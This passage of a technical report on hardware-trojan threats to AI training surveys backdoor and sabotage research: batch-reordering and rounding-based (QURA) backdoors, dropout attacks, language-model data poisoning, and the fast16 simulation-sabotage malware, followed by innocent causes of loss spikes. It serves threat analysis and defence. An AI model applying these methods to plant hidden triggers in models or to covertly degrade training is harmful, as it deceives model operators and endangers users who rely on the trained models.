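If the difference were zero, the weights would change exactly as they would after training on the poisoned batch, even though no example contained a trigger. Finding the best match is impractical, but Shumailov and colleagues found that random sampling worked well enough. Most models learned the backdoor after three to five such batches. The attacker has to repeat some examples and leave others out, so the attack does more than reorder a fixed dataset.

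The table shows how often a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with batches of 32 gave triggered images the attacker's label. In the last row, the attacker could not see the victim's model and trained a substitute on the same data.

| Training data | Flag-like trigger | Trigger of nine white lines |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, in random order | about 11% | about 11% |
| Poisoned | 99.7% | – |
| Clean, chosen with access to the model | 91% | 34% |
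| Clean, chosen with a substitute model | 56% | 18% |

With batches of 128, the substitute reached 68% for the flag-like trigger. Results varied a lot with the target class, and both triggers altered 30% of the image, so the attack is weaker than poisoning. Accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed.

This attack works entirely through the gradient. Hardware that added the right error to the gradient of an ordinary batch would change the weights in the same way, and inspecting the training data would not reveal it. But the right error is the difference between the attack batch's gradient and the ordinary batch's, computed over the whole model, and it changes as the weights change. Shumailov and colleagues needed a model, either the victim's or a substitute, to estimate which examples would produce the gradient they wanted.

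Simple sabotage required much less than planting a backdoor. Grouping examples into batches by the size of their losses reduced image classifiers to near-random accuracy. One epoch of bad ordering could set a model back for more than 90 epochs.

### Manipulated randomness

Other attacks exploit the random choices in training. Dropout, a method for reducing overfitting, sets a random share of a layer's activations to zero at each step. *Dropout Attacks* (Yuan, Oprea and Tan, 2023) describes an attacker who chooses which activations to drop, but not how many. Honest dropout could have produced the same outputs, so tampering is hard to prove. Tampering with stochastic rounding is hard to prove for the same reason, because both neighbouring values are valid results.

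Some of their attacks skew a model for or against a chosen class, but none plants a trigger. Precision is the share of the model's predictions of a class that are correct, and recall is the share of the class's images that the model labels correctly.

| Activations dropped | Labels needed | Dataset | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of every batch | No | CIFAR-10 | Accuracy fell from 82.8% to 79.4% |
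| The largest ones | No | CIFAR-10 | Accuracy fell from 82.8% to 10.5% |
| All those of one class | Yes | CIFAR-10 | Recall for that class fell from 84.5% to 0% |
| Chosen to keep some neurons for one class | Yes | CIFAR-100 | Precision for that class fell from 81.7% to 47.1% |

In the last attack, a tenth of the neurons in one layer saw only a few examples, all from the target class, and so became biased towards it. Overall accuracy was 61.2%, compared with 60.9% for clean models, so an operator who checked only the overall figure would have noticed nothing. (The attacked figures are from the best of five runs and the clean ones are averages.)

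A circuit could carry out the first two attacks because they need only the position or size of a number. The first barely worked, and the second was so destructive that anyone would notice it. Yuan and colleagues used labels to target a class.

Yuan and colleagues also built a version of the attack that doesn't use labels. Near the end of a classifier, images of the same class produce similar activations, so the attack groups the activations in a batch and treats one large group as a class. This version worked about as well as the one with labels, but the attacker couldn't choose the class. Yuan and colleagues call this limit fundamental, because working out which class an image belongs to is the problem the network is being trained to solve. Outside information, such as one example with a known label, would partly remove the limit.

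In *One RNG to Rule Them All*, Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026) examined how machine learning software generates random numbers. They found weak choices in several libraries, including seeds taken from the system clock and, in Keras, a default seed that is always the same string. To their knowledge, none of the frameworks ran a full set of statistical tests on its generators.

Their defence, RNGGuard, finds the random functions in a library and replaces unsafe calls with safe ones. This raised the time for an epoch of training a small image network from 15 seconds to 22. Another mode tests the random numbers as the program runs, which raised the time to 132 seconds. In training with added noise to protect privacy, the tests raised the time from 55 seconds to 571. Testing only one sequence in ten, alongside the training, cut it to 108 seconds.

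Prabhu and colleagues designed RNGGuard for software, so it can't inspect random bits that a rounding circuit generates and uses inside the chip. Its tests also use only 100 numbers at a time, which is too few to find a slight bias. The average of 100 random numbers between 0 and 1 typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.03. The operator would need to combine more than half a million numbers to detect reliably that the true average was 0.499.

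### Rounding directions that carry a backdoor

In *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in already trained models by controlling how their weights were rounded during quantization. Quantization converts a model's weights to a coarser format, such as 4-bit integers, so that the model can run on cheaper hardware. It normally rounds each weight to the nearest available value. In their attack, called QURA, the attacker chooses whether to round each weight up or down.

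Suppose gᵢ is the slope of the backdoor's loss with respect to weight i, where that loss measures how far the model is from giving the attacker's label to triggered inputs. If rounding changes the weight by Δwᵢ, the backdoor's loss changes by roughly

sum over weights of gᵢ × Δwᵢ

If a million weights each contribute one unit with a random sign, the total is typically about 1,000 units. If the attacker chooses every direction so that the contributions all have the same sign, the total is a million units. The errors add up across weights just as a steady bias adds up across training steps.

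Many of these choices would reduce the model's accuracy on clean inputs, so QURA also estimates how rounding each weight affects the results on those inputs. It fixes the rounding of weights where the backdoor and accuracy require the same direction, and of a few per cent of those where they conflict (more at 8 bits). It adjusts the rest to preserve accuracy. The table compares ordinary quantization with QURA for four of the models. SST-2 is a set of film reviews that the model labels as positive or negative.

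| Model and dataset | Bits | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, QURA | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 4 | 91.6% | 91.4% | 87.8% |
| | 8 | 92.1% | 88.9% | 35.1% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 4 | 64.1% | 63.2% | 100% |
| | 8 | 65.4% | 65.0% | 83.6% |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 4 | 96.4% | 97.3% | 99.99% |
| | 8 | 97.5% | 97.2% | 99.2% |
| BERT, SST-2 | 4 | 85.3% | 84.9% | 100% |
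| | 8 | 85.9% | 85.1% | 99.2% |

At 8 bits, the steps between values are about 16 times smaller than at 4 bits, so each rounding choice moves the weight less and the attack is usually weaker. The two transformers in the table were still vulnerable at 8 bits.

A control experiment is more informative about chips. When Chen and colleagues picked 20% of ResNet-18's weights at random, instead of by their effect on both the backdoor and ordinary accuracy, the backdoor worked on 2.1% of triggered images, the same as in the original model. Picking weights only for their effect on accuracy raised this to 7.8%. Picking them only for their effect on the backdoor raised it to 93.2%, but ordinary accuracy fell to 30.7%. The trigger also had to be optimised for the model. With the usual 6-by-6-pixel patch, the success rate fell from 87.8% to 3.3% when they did not optimise the pattern first.

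Rounding directions can carry a backdoor, but someone has to work them out. QURA did this using several hundred sample images with the trigger added, and the model's gradients for the attacker's label. A circuit that always rounds up does not choose directions this way, so its errors are unrelated to the backdoor's gradients and should help a backdoor little more than random errors would.

A chip that could choose rounding directions well during training would have more scope to alter the weights than QURA, because it could push the same weight at every update instead of once. It might also be harder to catch. Chen and colleagues suggest checking the quantized weights against the originals for suspicious differences. During training, however, the chip usually discards the unrounded results as soon as it has rounded them, so the operator would have to recompute them on trusted hardware.

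### What an arithmetic unit can see

A multiply-accumulate unit receives two numbers and a running sum. These values don't indicate which layer they belong to or what the input picture shows. The software assigns the same unit pieces of many layers in turn. The table lists the information that each attack used.

| Attack | Information it used | Could an arithmetic unit have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Memory faults | Which activations belong to one label | Not directly |
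| *FooBaR* | The class of each image, which neurons to fault, and later some weights | Not directly |
| Chosen clean data | Losses or gradients from a model, for many candidate examples | No |
| Dropping the largest activations | The size of each activation | Yes |
| Skewing a chosen class | Labels | Not directly |
| QURA | Sample data, a trigger, and gradients for the attacker's goal | No |

A circuit can still count operations and detect patterns in numbers. The number format or rounding method can also distinguish gradients from weights and activations, since many training recipes treat them differently. A trojan could therefore act on gradients alone without any information about the model.

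The arithmetic of training also reveals the labels. At the output of a classifier or language model, the gradient for each option's score is the predicted probability, minus 1 if the option is correct. If the model gives three options probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the second is correct, the gradients are 0.7, −0.8 and 0.1, so only the correct option has a negative gradient. A circuit could identify the label if it could determine that it was processing these gradients, and in what order.

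But this happens at the end of the forward pass, after the activations that *FooBaR* or the memory attack would alter. The trojan would have to record which example each number came from, or rely on the same examples recurring. It would need to do so across many units, since each handles only a fragment of the calculation. That would make it much larger than a circuit that rounds wrongly. A trojan in the chip's memory controller or scheduler might track the data more easily, but it would no longer be an arithmetic trojan.

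Both the memory attack and *FooBaR* needed an error that consistently accompanied one kind of example. The networks learned the association themselves, so the attacks worked even though the weights kept changing. Changing weights do rule out the approach of Warnecke and colleagues, whose inference trojan replaced known weights in a finished model.

An attacker might accept less control. In the memory attack and in *FooBaR*, the attacker found the trigger only after training, and the dropout attack without labels hit a class that nobody had chosen. If a trojan's errors depended on the data in some fixed way, a network might learn to rely on them, and the attacker could later search the finished model for inputs that have the same effect. This would be a kind of backdoor, though its behaviour would depend largely on luck. None of these experiments tested this, or planted a backdoor with a small,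 steady arithmetic error.

An attacker who controls the training software, or whole workers as in *A Little Is Enough*, has a much easier job. *(A)iSpy* (2026) describes a trojan in a training library, where it can access the parameters, the data and the loss.

### How few examples a backdoor needs

The best reason to take the threat more seriously comes from data poisoning. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that a few bad updates don't disappear among the trillions of words a language model learns from. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

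With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked in models of every size, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100, it did not work. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. In fine-tuning experiments too, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data.

If the same holds for hardware, a trojan could be inactive for almost the whole training run. In *LLM-PRISM*, defects active in at most 1% of training steps caused no statistically significant change in the finished model's perplexity. That result can't rule out a backdoor, because a backdoored model behaves normally on ordinary text. The poisoned models wrote coherent text until the trigger appeared.

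Combined with the work on clean data, this suggests that a few hundred well-chosen errors in the gradient could be enough to plant a backdoor. But each poisoned document contributes a gradient for every weight in the model, up to 13 billion of them, and together these gradients link the trigger to the gibberish. The training software computes them from the poisoned text. A trojan could act very rarely, but its errors would have to be extremely well chosen to produce a similar pattern without that text.

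The attacker could also supply the text that activates the trojan. But anyone who can slip 250 documents into the training data doesn't need a trojan to plant a backdoor like this one. A trojan would be attractive only if the operator controlled the data tightly enough to prevent poisoning, and then the text that activates it might not get through either.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that this result involved a simple target, gibberish, and models far smaller than frontier ones, and that a complex behaviour such as stealing data might need more than 250 documents. Souly and colleagues did plant a more precise backdoor, which made a model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German after the trigger. In that experiment, the model needed more poisoned examples in total when many were packed into each batch. They tentatively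 suggest that the number of separate updates matters. If so, a trojan would do better to act many times than to make one large error.

The German backdoor also faded slowly when training continued on clean text, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed in. A trojan could keep renewing its backdoor while the model trained on the affected chips. Further training on chips without the trojan might weaken the backdoor, and Breier and colleagues expect retraining without faults to remove theirs.

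## The fast16 malware and deliberate sabotage of calculations

The best-documented case of someone secretly corrupting calculations is fast16, malware from about 2005 that altered the results of physics simulations. Its developers had to work out how to make errors that do harm and still look plausible. The designer of an arithmetic trojan would face the same problem, although fast16 was software rather than a circuit and had nothing to do with neural networks.

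In 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). One tool contained a list of drivers, low-level programs that run inside the operating system. The list helped NSA operators recognise other hackers' malware on a computer they had entered. The entry for fast16 read, "Nothing to see here – carry on".

Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne found a sample of the malware in 2019 on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files, but could not work out what it did. SentinelOne published an explanation, *fast16*, on 23 April 2026. By then the main file had been on VirusTotal for almost nine years, and only one antivirus engine flagged it.

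### How it selected programs

The fast16 driver started with Windows and monitored program files as the computer read them from disk. It ignored any program without a marker left by Intel's compiler and compared the rest with 101 rules, most of which described particular sequences of machine instructions. When it found a match, it changed the copy in memory but not the file on disk, so inspecting the file would have revealed nothing. Warnecke and colleagues' hardware trojan had the same advantage, because it replaced weights only as the chip read them in.

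Most of the inserted code only redirected the program, as malware often does. One larger block scaled the numbers in three of the program's internal arrays.

To find the intended targets, SentinelOne searched a large collection of software from the period for the same instruction sequences. Fewer than ten files matched two or more of them. The strongest matches were three engineering packages: LS-DYNA 970, which simulates crashes and explosions; PKPM, which Chinese engineers use to design buildings; and MOHID, a Portuguese program for modelling water.

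Such a match shows only that a program contains similar instructions. In May 2026, Symantec's *Fast16* confirmed LS-DYNA as a target and added AUTODYN, another program for simulating explosions. Some of the rules may target a further program that Symantec could not identify. The matching instructions are still the only evidence that PKPM and MOHID were targets. Every PKPM file for which SentinelOne gives a build date is newer than the fast16 driver, so fast16's developers can't have written the rules for those files. But older versions may have contained the same code.

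### What it changed

Even in a program it targeted, fast16 did nothing during most simulations. In LS-DYNA, it checked whether the user had chosen one of three equations of state designed for explosives. (An equation of state gives a material's pressure from properties such as density and energy.) fast16 then waited until the simulated material's density reached 30 grams per cubic centimetre.

The first outside analysis, Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026), worked out most of this logic within days but did not identify what was being simulated. It found a reference value of 19.0 in the code, which the physicist David Albright, who worked with Symantec, recognised as the density of uranium. Uranium reaches a density of 30 only under a powerful shock, as in an implosion bomb, where explosives squeeze a uranium core until a chain reaction starts. An engineer who tested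 an infected copy of LS-DYNA by simulating a car crash would have got the right answer.

Above that density, fast16 reduced the numbers that represent pressure in the material. The reduction grew in a straight line from nothing at 30 to a preset level at a higher "end density". If f is the fraction of the true value that remains at the end density, E, then at a density d between 30 and E the program used

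true value × [1 − (1 − f) × (d − 30)/(E − 30)]

The table applies this formula to the settings Symantec published. Albright estimates that if Iran was the target, its simulations probably reached densities of about 31 to 33, so the last two columns are the most relevant.

| Program | End density | Left at end density | Left at 31 | Left at 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LS-DYNA | 60 | 1% | 97% | 90% |
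| AUTODYN | 60 | 42% | 98% | 94% |
| AUTODYN | 40 | 10% | 91% | 73% |
| AUTODYN | 47 | 10% | 95% | 84% |
| AUTODYN | 48 | 8% | 95% | 85% |

In the unidentified program, fast16 cut the values to 10% of their original size at once. These errors are far larger than rounding errors. *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*, by the Chinese security company Antiy, puts the changes beyond the fifth or sixth significant digit, but Symantec's figures contradict this.

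The errors also compounded, because this kind of simulation advances in tiny time steps that each start from the results of the last. Reversemode's *Did Israel Present a Video of Fast16 in Action?* (2026) explains that lowering the pressure made the simulated uranium unnaturally soft, so it resisted less and the next step compressed it too far. When Symantec tested the altered calculation at a density of around 33, the material compressed more than it should have.

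What the engineers would have concluded is less clear. According to journalist Kim Zetter's Zero Day report, *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests, Likely in Iran*, the low pressures would have convinced them that their design had failed. But extra compression would make a design look better than it was. One altered simulation could show both low pressures and extra compression, and Symantec leaves open whether the results pointed to success, failure or just an anomaly.

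### Keeping the errors plausible

Albright told Zero Day that a reduction of 1% to 5% would probably not have looked unusual on the engineers' graphs. With the LS-DYNA settings, the reduction stays within 5% up to a density of about 31.5. At higher densities, the engineers were more likely to notice. Fast16 also changed the pressure without adjusting everything that depends on it, and Symantec says an expert might have spotted the resulting inconsistencies.

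The choice of range helped to hide the errors. Reversemode notes that public measurements of uranium become scarce above a density of 30, because the data are useful for designing weapons. The simulation still had a correct answer, namely the one a clean copy of the program would have computed from the same inputs. But engineers who had only the infected copy could not look that answer up, and testing it by experiment would have been very difficult.

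### The same wrong answer on every computer

An engineer who doubts a result can rerun the calculation on another machine, and the developers of fast16 seem to have planned for this. They packaged the driver with a worm, a program that copies itself between computers. The worm spread through ordinary Windows file sharing and relied on weak or default administrator passwords. According to Symantec, it checked network addresses to keep from spreading beyond the target's network.

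SentinelOne concludes that fast16 was meant to produce equivalent errors across a whole facility. If engineers had repeated a calculation on a second computer there, it would probably have had the same infection and returned the same wrong pressures, making them more confident in the result. In NPR's *Can computer hackers get inside your mind?*, Guerrero-Saade suggests that the engineers would have doubted their own competence long before they doubted the computers.

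Comparing machines' results does not reveal a fault they share. Two chips with the same skewed rounding would agree to the last bit, and an operator would take the agreement as proof that both worked correctly. The comparison helps only if one machine is free of the fault, which is the reason to test chips of different designs against each other.

The worm did not install itself on a computer if it found any of 18 security products, presumably to avoid detection. A simulation on one of those computers would have given the correct answer, and its disagreement with the results from infected machines could have exposed the sabotage. A fault built into every chip would leave no unaffected computers for comparison.

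### Author, victims and damage

The code's timestamps date from the summer of 2005, and its rules cover nine or ten builds of the simulation software. Its activation conditions fit the simulation of a nuclear implosion and little else. The leaked list shows that the NSA knew the name fast16.

Who wrote fast16 has only been inferred. The NSA's instruction to carry on suggests that the malware belonged to the agency or an ally, and the physics required expertise that few organisations had. Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026) describes it as almost certainly the work of a state and probably American. When NPR asked, the NSA and the CIA would neither confirm nor deny involvement, and the Israeli military did not reply.

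The evidence that Iran was the victim is also circumstantial, though fairly strong. Iranian scientists used LS-DYNA in explosives research, and Albright says academic publications show that both confirmed programs were in use in Iran at the time. He told Zero Day that the timing, the access required and the focus on uranium point to Iran, but that he could not exclude North Korea or possibly Syria.

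The dates also fit a wider campaign. The United States and Israel are widely believed to have created Stuxnet, malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges while showing their operators normal readings. SentinelOne dates fast16 to at least five years before Stuxnet, but Antiy objects that this counts back from Stuxnet's discovery in 2010, although Stuxnet had been in Iran since 2007. Zetter adds that preparations for Stuxnet were under way in 2005, which makes the two operations roughly contemporary. Antiy praises the technical work in the fast16 research but considers its publication to be psychological warfare on behalf of the United States.

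There is even less evidence of damage. No victim has come forward. Symantec noticed that the malware's developers added rules for an older version of the targeted software after those for a newer one. The engineers may have seen strange results, blamed the new version and gone back to the old one, leading the attackers to target that version too. If so, the victims noticed the effects of the sabotage but misdiagnosed them. Albright doubts that the false results were ever used in a physical device, and expects that the main effects were wasted time and low morale.

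One piece of possible evidence is a video that Israel's prime minister presented in 2018 as an Iranian simulation of an implosion. Reversemode measured the core in the video and estimated that its density rose about 2.5 times, to around 47, which seems far beyond what Iran could have achieved. This is close to one of the end densities in fast16's settings, but two details weaken the match. Symantec lists the value of 47 for AUTODYN, while the video came from LS-DYNA, and the end density only sets how fast the reduction grows, without stopping a simulation there. Reversemode takes the possibility seriously but leaves the judgment to physicists.

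### How a trojan in training would differ

The developers of fast16 knew which program they were attacking, where it stored the density and what that number meant, but none of this information is available inside a multiply-accumulate unit.

The method would not transfer directly to neural network training either. Fast16 multiplied pressures by a factor below 1, which did harm because it left the forces compressing the uranium at full strength. Multiplying every gradient in a training run by 0.9 would do little, since Adam divides out any constant factor. An attacker would need an error that similarly upset a balance in training, such as the balance between gradient contributions that should cancel.

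Malware is also easier to adapt than a hardware trojan. If Symantec's reading is right, the attackers learned which software version their victims were using and wrote new rules for it. A manufacturer can't rewire a chip after selling it, so an operator who changed the number format or the order of operations might escape a hardware trojan by accident, unless the trojan was programmable.

Fast16 was software, so a victim who found it could remove it from the computers and rerun the simulations. Anyone with a copy could study it, as researchers did two decades later. By contrast, removing an arithmetic trojan from hardware means replacing the chips, and studying one means examining the circuit or inferring its behaviour from outputs.

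The victim of fast16 could, in principle, have checked the whole result against one from a clean computer. This comparison would not work for a finished model, because training runs usually produce different weights even on healthy machines. An operator would have to catch the wrong arithmetic during training or replay parts of the run on trusted hardware.

### Why a state might degrade a rival's training run

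The fast16 case suggests that at least one state thought it worthwhile to corrupt a rival's calculations quietly instead of destroying its computers. SentinelOne calls it a harbinger of attacks on very expensive computing work of national importance, a category that includes frontier training runs.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argues that states will sabotage any rival that seems close to dominance in AI. It calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. The states' options range from spying to missile strikes on data centres. Hackers could quietly degrade training so that the finished model performs poorly, and insiders could tamper with weights, training data or chip factories. The paper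 compares this covert sabotage to Stuxnet.

This is evidence that the motive is plausible, but the three writers are outside government and are recommending a strategy, so it doesn't show that any government has acted on it. Their argument also depends on deterrence, which works only if the rival knows that sabotage is likely, so a trojan that nobody noticed could slow a rival down but not deter it.

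A state with a motive for sabotage would not necessarily choose an arithmetic trojan. It would have to put the trojan into the chips long before it knew which models they would train, and the same chips might end up in its own data centres or those of its allies. Malware like fast16 could alter the matrix libraries on a training cluster after the run had begun, and its developers could test it on the software the victim used. A hardware trojan would be more attractive against a rival that protected its software well but had to buy its chips from abroad.

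## Ordinary loss spikes and their known causes

The engineers targeted by fast16 may have blamed its effects on a new version of their software. An operator whose training run failed because of a trojan would have many more innocent explanations. Loss spikes are common in large runs and have many known causes, and engineers often get past them without identifying the cause.

### What engineers see

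Engineers mainly watch the loss and the gradient norm, which is the length of the whole gradient. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open-source language models, gives an unusually full record of both. It counts a spike when the loss rises more than five typical fluctuations above its recent median. Runs that went wrong resumed from a saved checkpoint, and a rollback here means going back further than the latest one. The table separates spikes in the final model's history from those on branches that were later discarded.

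| Parameters | Spikes in the final history | Spikes on discarded branches | Rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 65 | 2 | 3 |
| 3.7 billion | 225 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 billion | 403 | 106 | 43 |
| 32 billion | 100 | 5 | 13 |
| 36 billion | 30 | 3 | 5 |
| 375 billion | 154 | 222 | 40 |

Most spikes in the largest model were short. One lasted a single step and raised the loss from 0.89 to 1.07, but another raised it from about 0.9 to 5.4 and kept it above 2 for 151 steps. The gradient norm gave little warning. Spikes were more likely only in the ten steps after a high norm, and that high norm may already have been part of the spike.

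Training software also logs invalid numbers (NaNs) and the steps it skips because of them. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) reports no NaNs and no skipped steps in 800 steps of fine-tuning on 128 Huawei chips.

Some engineers also track the size of the activations, which can expose problems that the loss does not. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many small subnetworks called experts. In the last layers, the outputs of one or two experts grew explosively while the loss curve stayed the same. The developers found the problem by comparing the largest expert output with the median. Such monitoring is demanding because a run on 4,096 GPUs produces nearly six million measurements per step.

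### High learning rates and stale estimates

In the one-weight model, each step overshoots by more than the last if the curvature exceeds 2 divided by the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.1, that limit is 20.

*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) shows how this can produce a spike with just two weights and a loss of ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². The loss is zero along a curved valley, and the curvature across the valley is w₁² + w₂². At w₁ = 5 and w₂ = 0.2 the curvature is about 25, so at a learning rate of 0.1 the weights bounce between the valley's walls and the loss rises. They can then settle in a flatter part of the valley, and the loss falls again. Whether spikes in large runs work this way is an open problem.

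Lowering the learning rate often helps, but it has drawbacks. For the chemistry models in *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025), a much lower rate prevented spikes but slowed training and made the final loss worse.

Adam can cause spikes even at a low learning rate, because its running estimate of each gradient's size lags behind the gradient. A higher β₂ makes the lag longer. Suppose a weight's gradient suddenly becomes ten times larger. With β₂ at 0.999, the estimate rises by only 5%, so without momentum the next update is about 9.5 times its usual size. With β₂ at 0.95, the update is about 4.1 times its usual size.

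*A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Molybog, Albert and colleagues, 2023), from Meta, gave an early version of this explanation. It compared four models. The two smallest, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, trained without explosive spikes, while the largest, with 546 billion, had many. In the largest model's early layers, the gradients became so small that the weights almost stopped moving. An unusual batch could then produce a larger gradient and make Adam's updates to those layers jump. In the recorded spikes, the gradients in the early layers exploded one step before the loss did.

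Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, reproduced the effect on a one-weight quadratic loss. As the gradients shrank, Adam's estimate of their squared size also shrank, which made the updates larger relative to the gradients. At step 782 training became unstable and the gradients began to grow, but the estimate kept falling until step 845. With β₂ at 0.5 and less momentum, the loss fluctuated slightly but didn't spike. In a language model with 187 million parameters, lowering β₂ from 0.999 made spikes less frequent. Lowering it doesn't eliminate them, since spikes still occurred in the *K2-Horizon* models, which all used 0.95.

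Planned changes to a run can also cause loss spikes. *COPUS* (2026) reports spikes when the batch size increased, because the learning rate rose with it while Adam's estimate still reflected the old gradients.

### Growing attention scores and unusual batches

The GPT-2 failure in BF16 attention involved growing attention scores, which can also destabilise training without a rounding bias. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) describes how the largest score can rise steadily until each token attends almost entirely to one other token and the gradients spike. Engineers can limit the scores by normalising the queries and keys (QK normalisation), or by shrinking the query and key weights when a score passes a threshold (QK clipping). In *Controlling changes to attention logits* (2025), clipping did not prevent instability at the highest learning rate.

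High attention scores can be harmless. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) measured scores of about 4,800 in a widely used 7-billion-parameter model, where more than 25 attention heads exceeded the usual clipping limit of 100. The scores barely grew during further training, so clipping was unnecessary.

Engineers often suspect the data when the loss spikes. *BioMatrix* (2026) attributes its loss spikes to occasional batches with large gradients from a mixture of text, biological sequences and molecular structures. The loss recovered by itself each time, and checkpoints from before and after the spikes performed about equally well on held-out data.

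A batch may only trigger a spike whose underlying cause lies elsewhere, though. When Google trained PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, in 2022, it skipped the batches around each spike. It later fed the skipped data to the model, and the spikes did not return, as Molybog and colleagues recount. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) found that, in small models, skipping the triggering batches only postponed the next spike. Ignoring the 0.2% of tokens with the highest loss suppressed visible spikes, but the models learned less well.

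### Software and low precision

Software can cause failures that look like faulty hardware. *Step 3.5 Flash* used the Muon optimiser, which transforms each update through a series of matrix multiplications. Early runs occasionally had sharp loss spikes from which they never recovered. The spikes were not repeatable, and resuming from a nearby checkpoint often avoided them, much as with an intermittent hardware fault. But simulations suggested that rounding errors in BF16 additions sometimes built up into extreme values. The developers switched these multiplications to the more precise FP16, and the spikes stopped.

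Chen and colleagues studied a slower failure, which they call a time bomb. It starts in the output layer, which gives every possible next token a score. The gradients of these scores always add up to zero, as in the earlier example of 0.7, −0.8 and 0.1. Adam divides the gradients of different tokens by different amounts, so the results no longer add up to zero and the average score drifts. For example, dividing those three gradients by 0.5, 1 and 0.1 gives 1.4, −0.8 and 1, which add up to 1.6.

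This drift is harmless in exact arithmetic, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, but in BF16, rounding can erase those differences. For example, scores of 2.5 and 2 make the first token about 1.65 times as likely as the second. If both scores drift up by 256, they become 258.5 and 258. BF16 values in that range are 2 apart, so both scores round to 258 and the tokens become equally likely.

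Chen and colleagues trained models with 28 million parameters on 16 billion tokens. Models that used BF16 for both the output layer's calculations and its stored weights failed first, and those that used it only for the calculations failed later. With an FP32 output layer, all five runs stayed stable. Three other remedies, which limit the growth of the scores, also prevented the failure. The experiments used higher learning rates than normal to provoke spikes, so large runs may behave differently. Still, a trojan that made the output layer less precise would presumably make this failure happen sooner, and engineers would find a well-documented innocent cause.

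### Block-scaled formats

Su, Kwun and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats*, trained nearly a thousand language models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. They compared BF16 with microscaling (MX) formats, in which 32 numbers of six or eight bits share a scale factor. The BF16 runs converged. When both weights and activations were in MX formats, every combination of formats they tried produced some runs that diverged and never recovered. These were mostly larger models that trained for longer. The gradient norm usually rose gradually before the loss jumped, which suggested a systematic error in the gradients.

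To find the cause, researchers trained a small network to imitate another. The small network failed in a similar way, and removing layer normalisation made it more stable in low precision. Layer normalisation rescales each token's vector to a standard size, then multiplies each entry by a learned weight. These weights often end up with similar values.

Su and colleagues give an example of such weights in E4M3, the 8-bit format whose largest value is 448. The scale factor is the largest power of two that doesn't exceed the biggest number in the block, divided by 2⁸. Here the biggest number is 0.904, so the scale is 2⁻¹ ÷ 2⁸, or 1/512. (The paper prints 2⁻⁸, but its own formula gives 2⁻⁹.)

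| Weight | Divided by the scale | Stored as | Value used | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.884 | 452 | 448 | 0.875 | −1.0% |
| 0.885 | 453 | 448 | 0.875 | −1.1% |
| 0.896 | 459 | 448 | 0.875 | −2.4% |
| 0.897 | 459 | 448 | 0.875 | −2.5% |
| 0.904 | 463 | 448 | 0.875 | −3.2% |

All five exceed 448, so the format clamps them to the same value, which is too small for all of them. The error is largest for weights just below 1. For example, 0.99 also becomes 0.875, which is 12% too low.

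In the backward pass, gradients are multiplied by the same weights on their way to earlier layers. A weight that is 2.5% too small makes the gradient passing through it 2.5% too small as well. Su and colleagues therefore model the computed gradient as

computed gradient = (1 + ζ) × true gradient

where ζ stands for the relative error. By Ajalloeian and Stich's theorem, an error that scales with the gradient does little lasting harm while it stays smaller than the gradient. If it grows larger, it can reverse the update. With ζ at −2, for example, the weight would move the wrong way by a full step.

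Su and colleagues estimated the rounding error by comparing the gradients of an FP32 run and an MX run that started from the same point. The difference shrank at first, then grew to about twice the length of the FP32 gradient, and the loss diverged. But the two runs had different weights by then, so part of the difference probably came from the weights rather than rounding.

Su and colleagues got stronger evidence by changing the precision in the middle of a run. One version of the small network was stable in FP32 but diverged at about step 5,090 in E4M3. They repeated the run with the same data and made one change at either step 4,500 or step 5,080.

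| Change | At step 4,500 | At step 5,080 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in FP32 | Prevented failure | Delayed it |
| No MX in the backward pass | Prevented failure | Delayed it |
| Activations in BF16 | Delayed it | Delayed it |
| Layer-norm weights not in MX | Delayed it | Delayed it |
| Scale factor doubled | Did not help | Did not help |

Protecting the layer-norm weights delayed the failure but did not prevent it, so they were not the only cause. About 1% of the activations were also clamped. Doubling the scale factor prevents clamping, but E4M3 has only three fraction bits, so all five weights in the example would still round to 0.875.

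By step 5,080 the weights were already so damaged that even FP32 could not keep the run from failing. An operator who suspected the hardware and moved a failing run to trusted chips too late would therefore see it fail there too, and might wrongly clear the original chips.

In the language models, either keeping activations in BF16 or using MX only in the forward pass stabilized all the 8-bit runs. Su and colleagues emulated the formats in software and used small models. NVIDIA avoided such failures in much larger FP4 runs.

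### How laboratories respond

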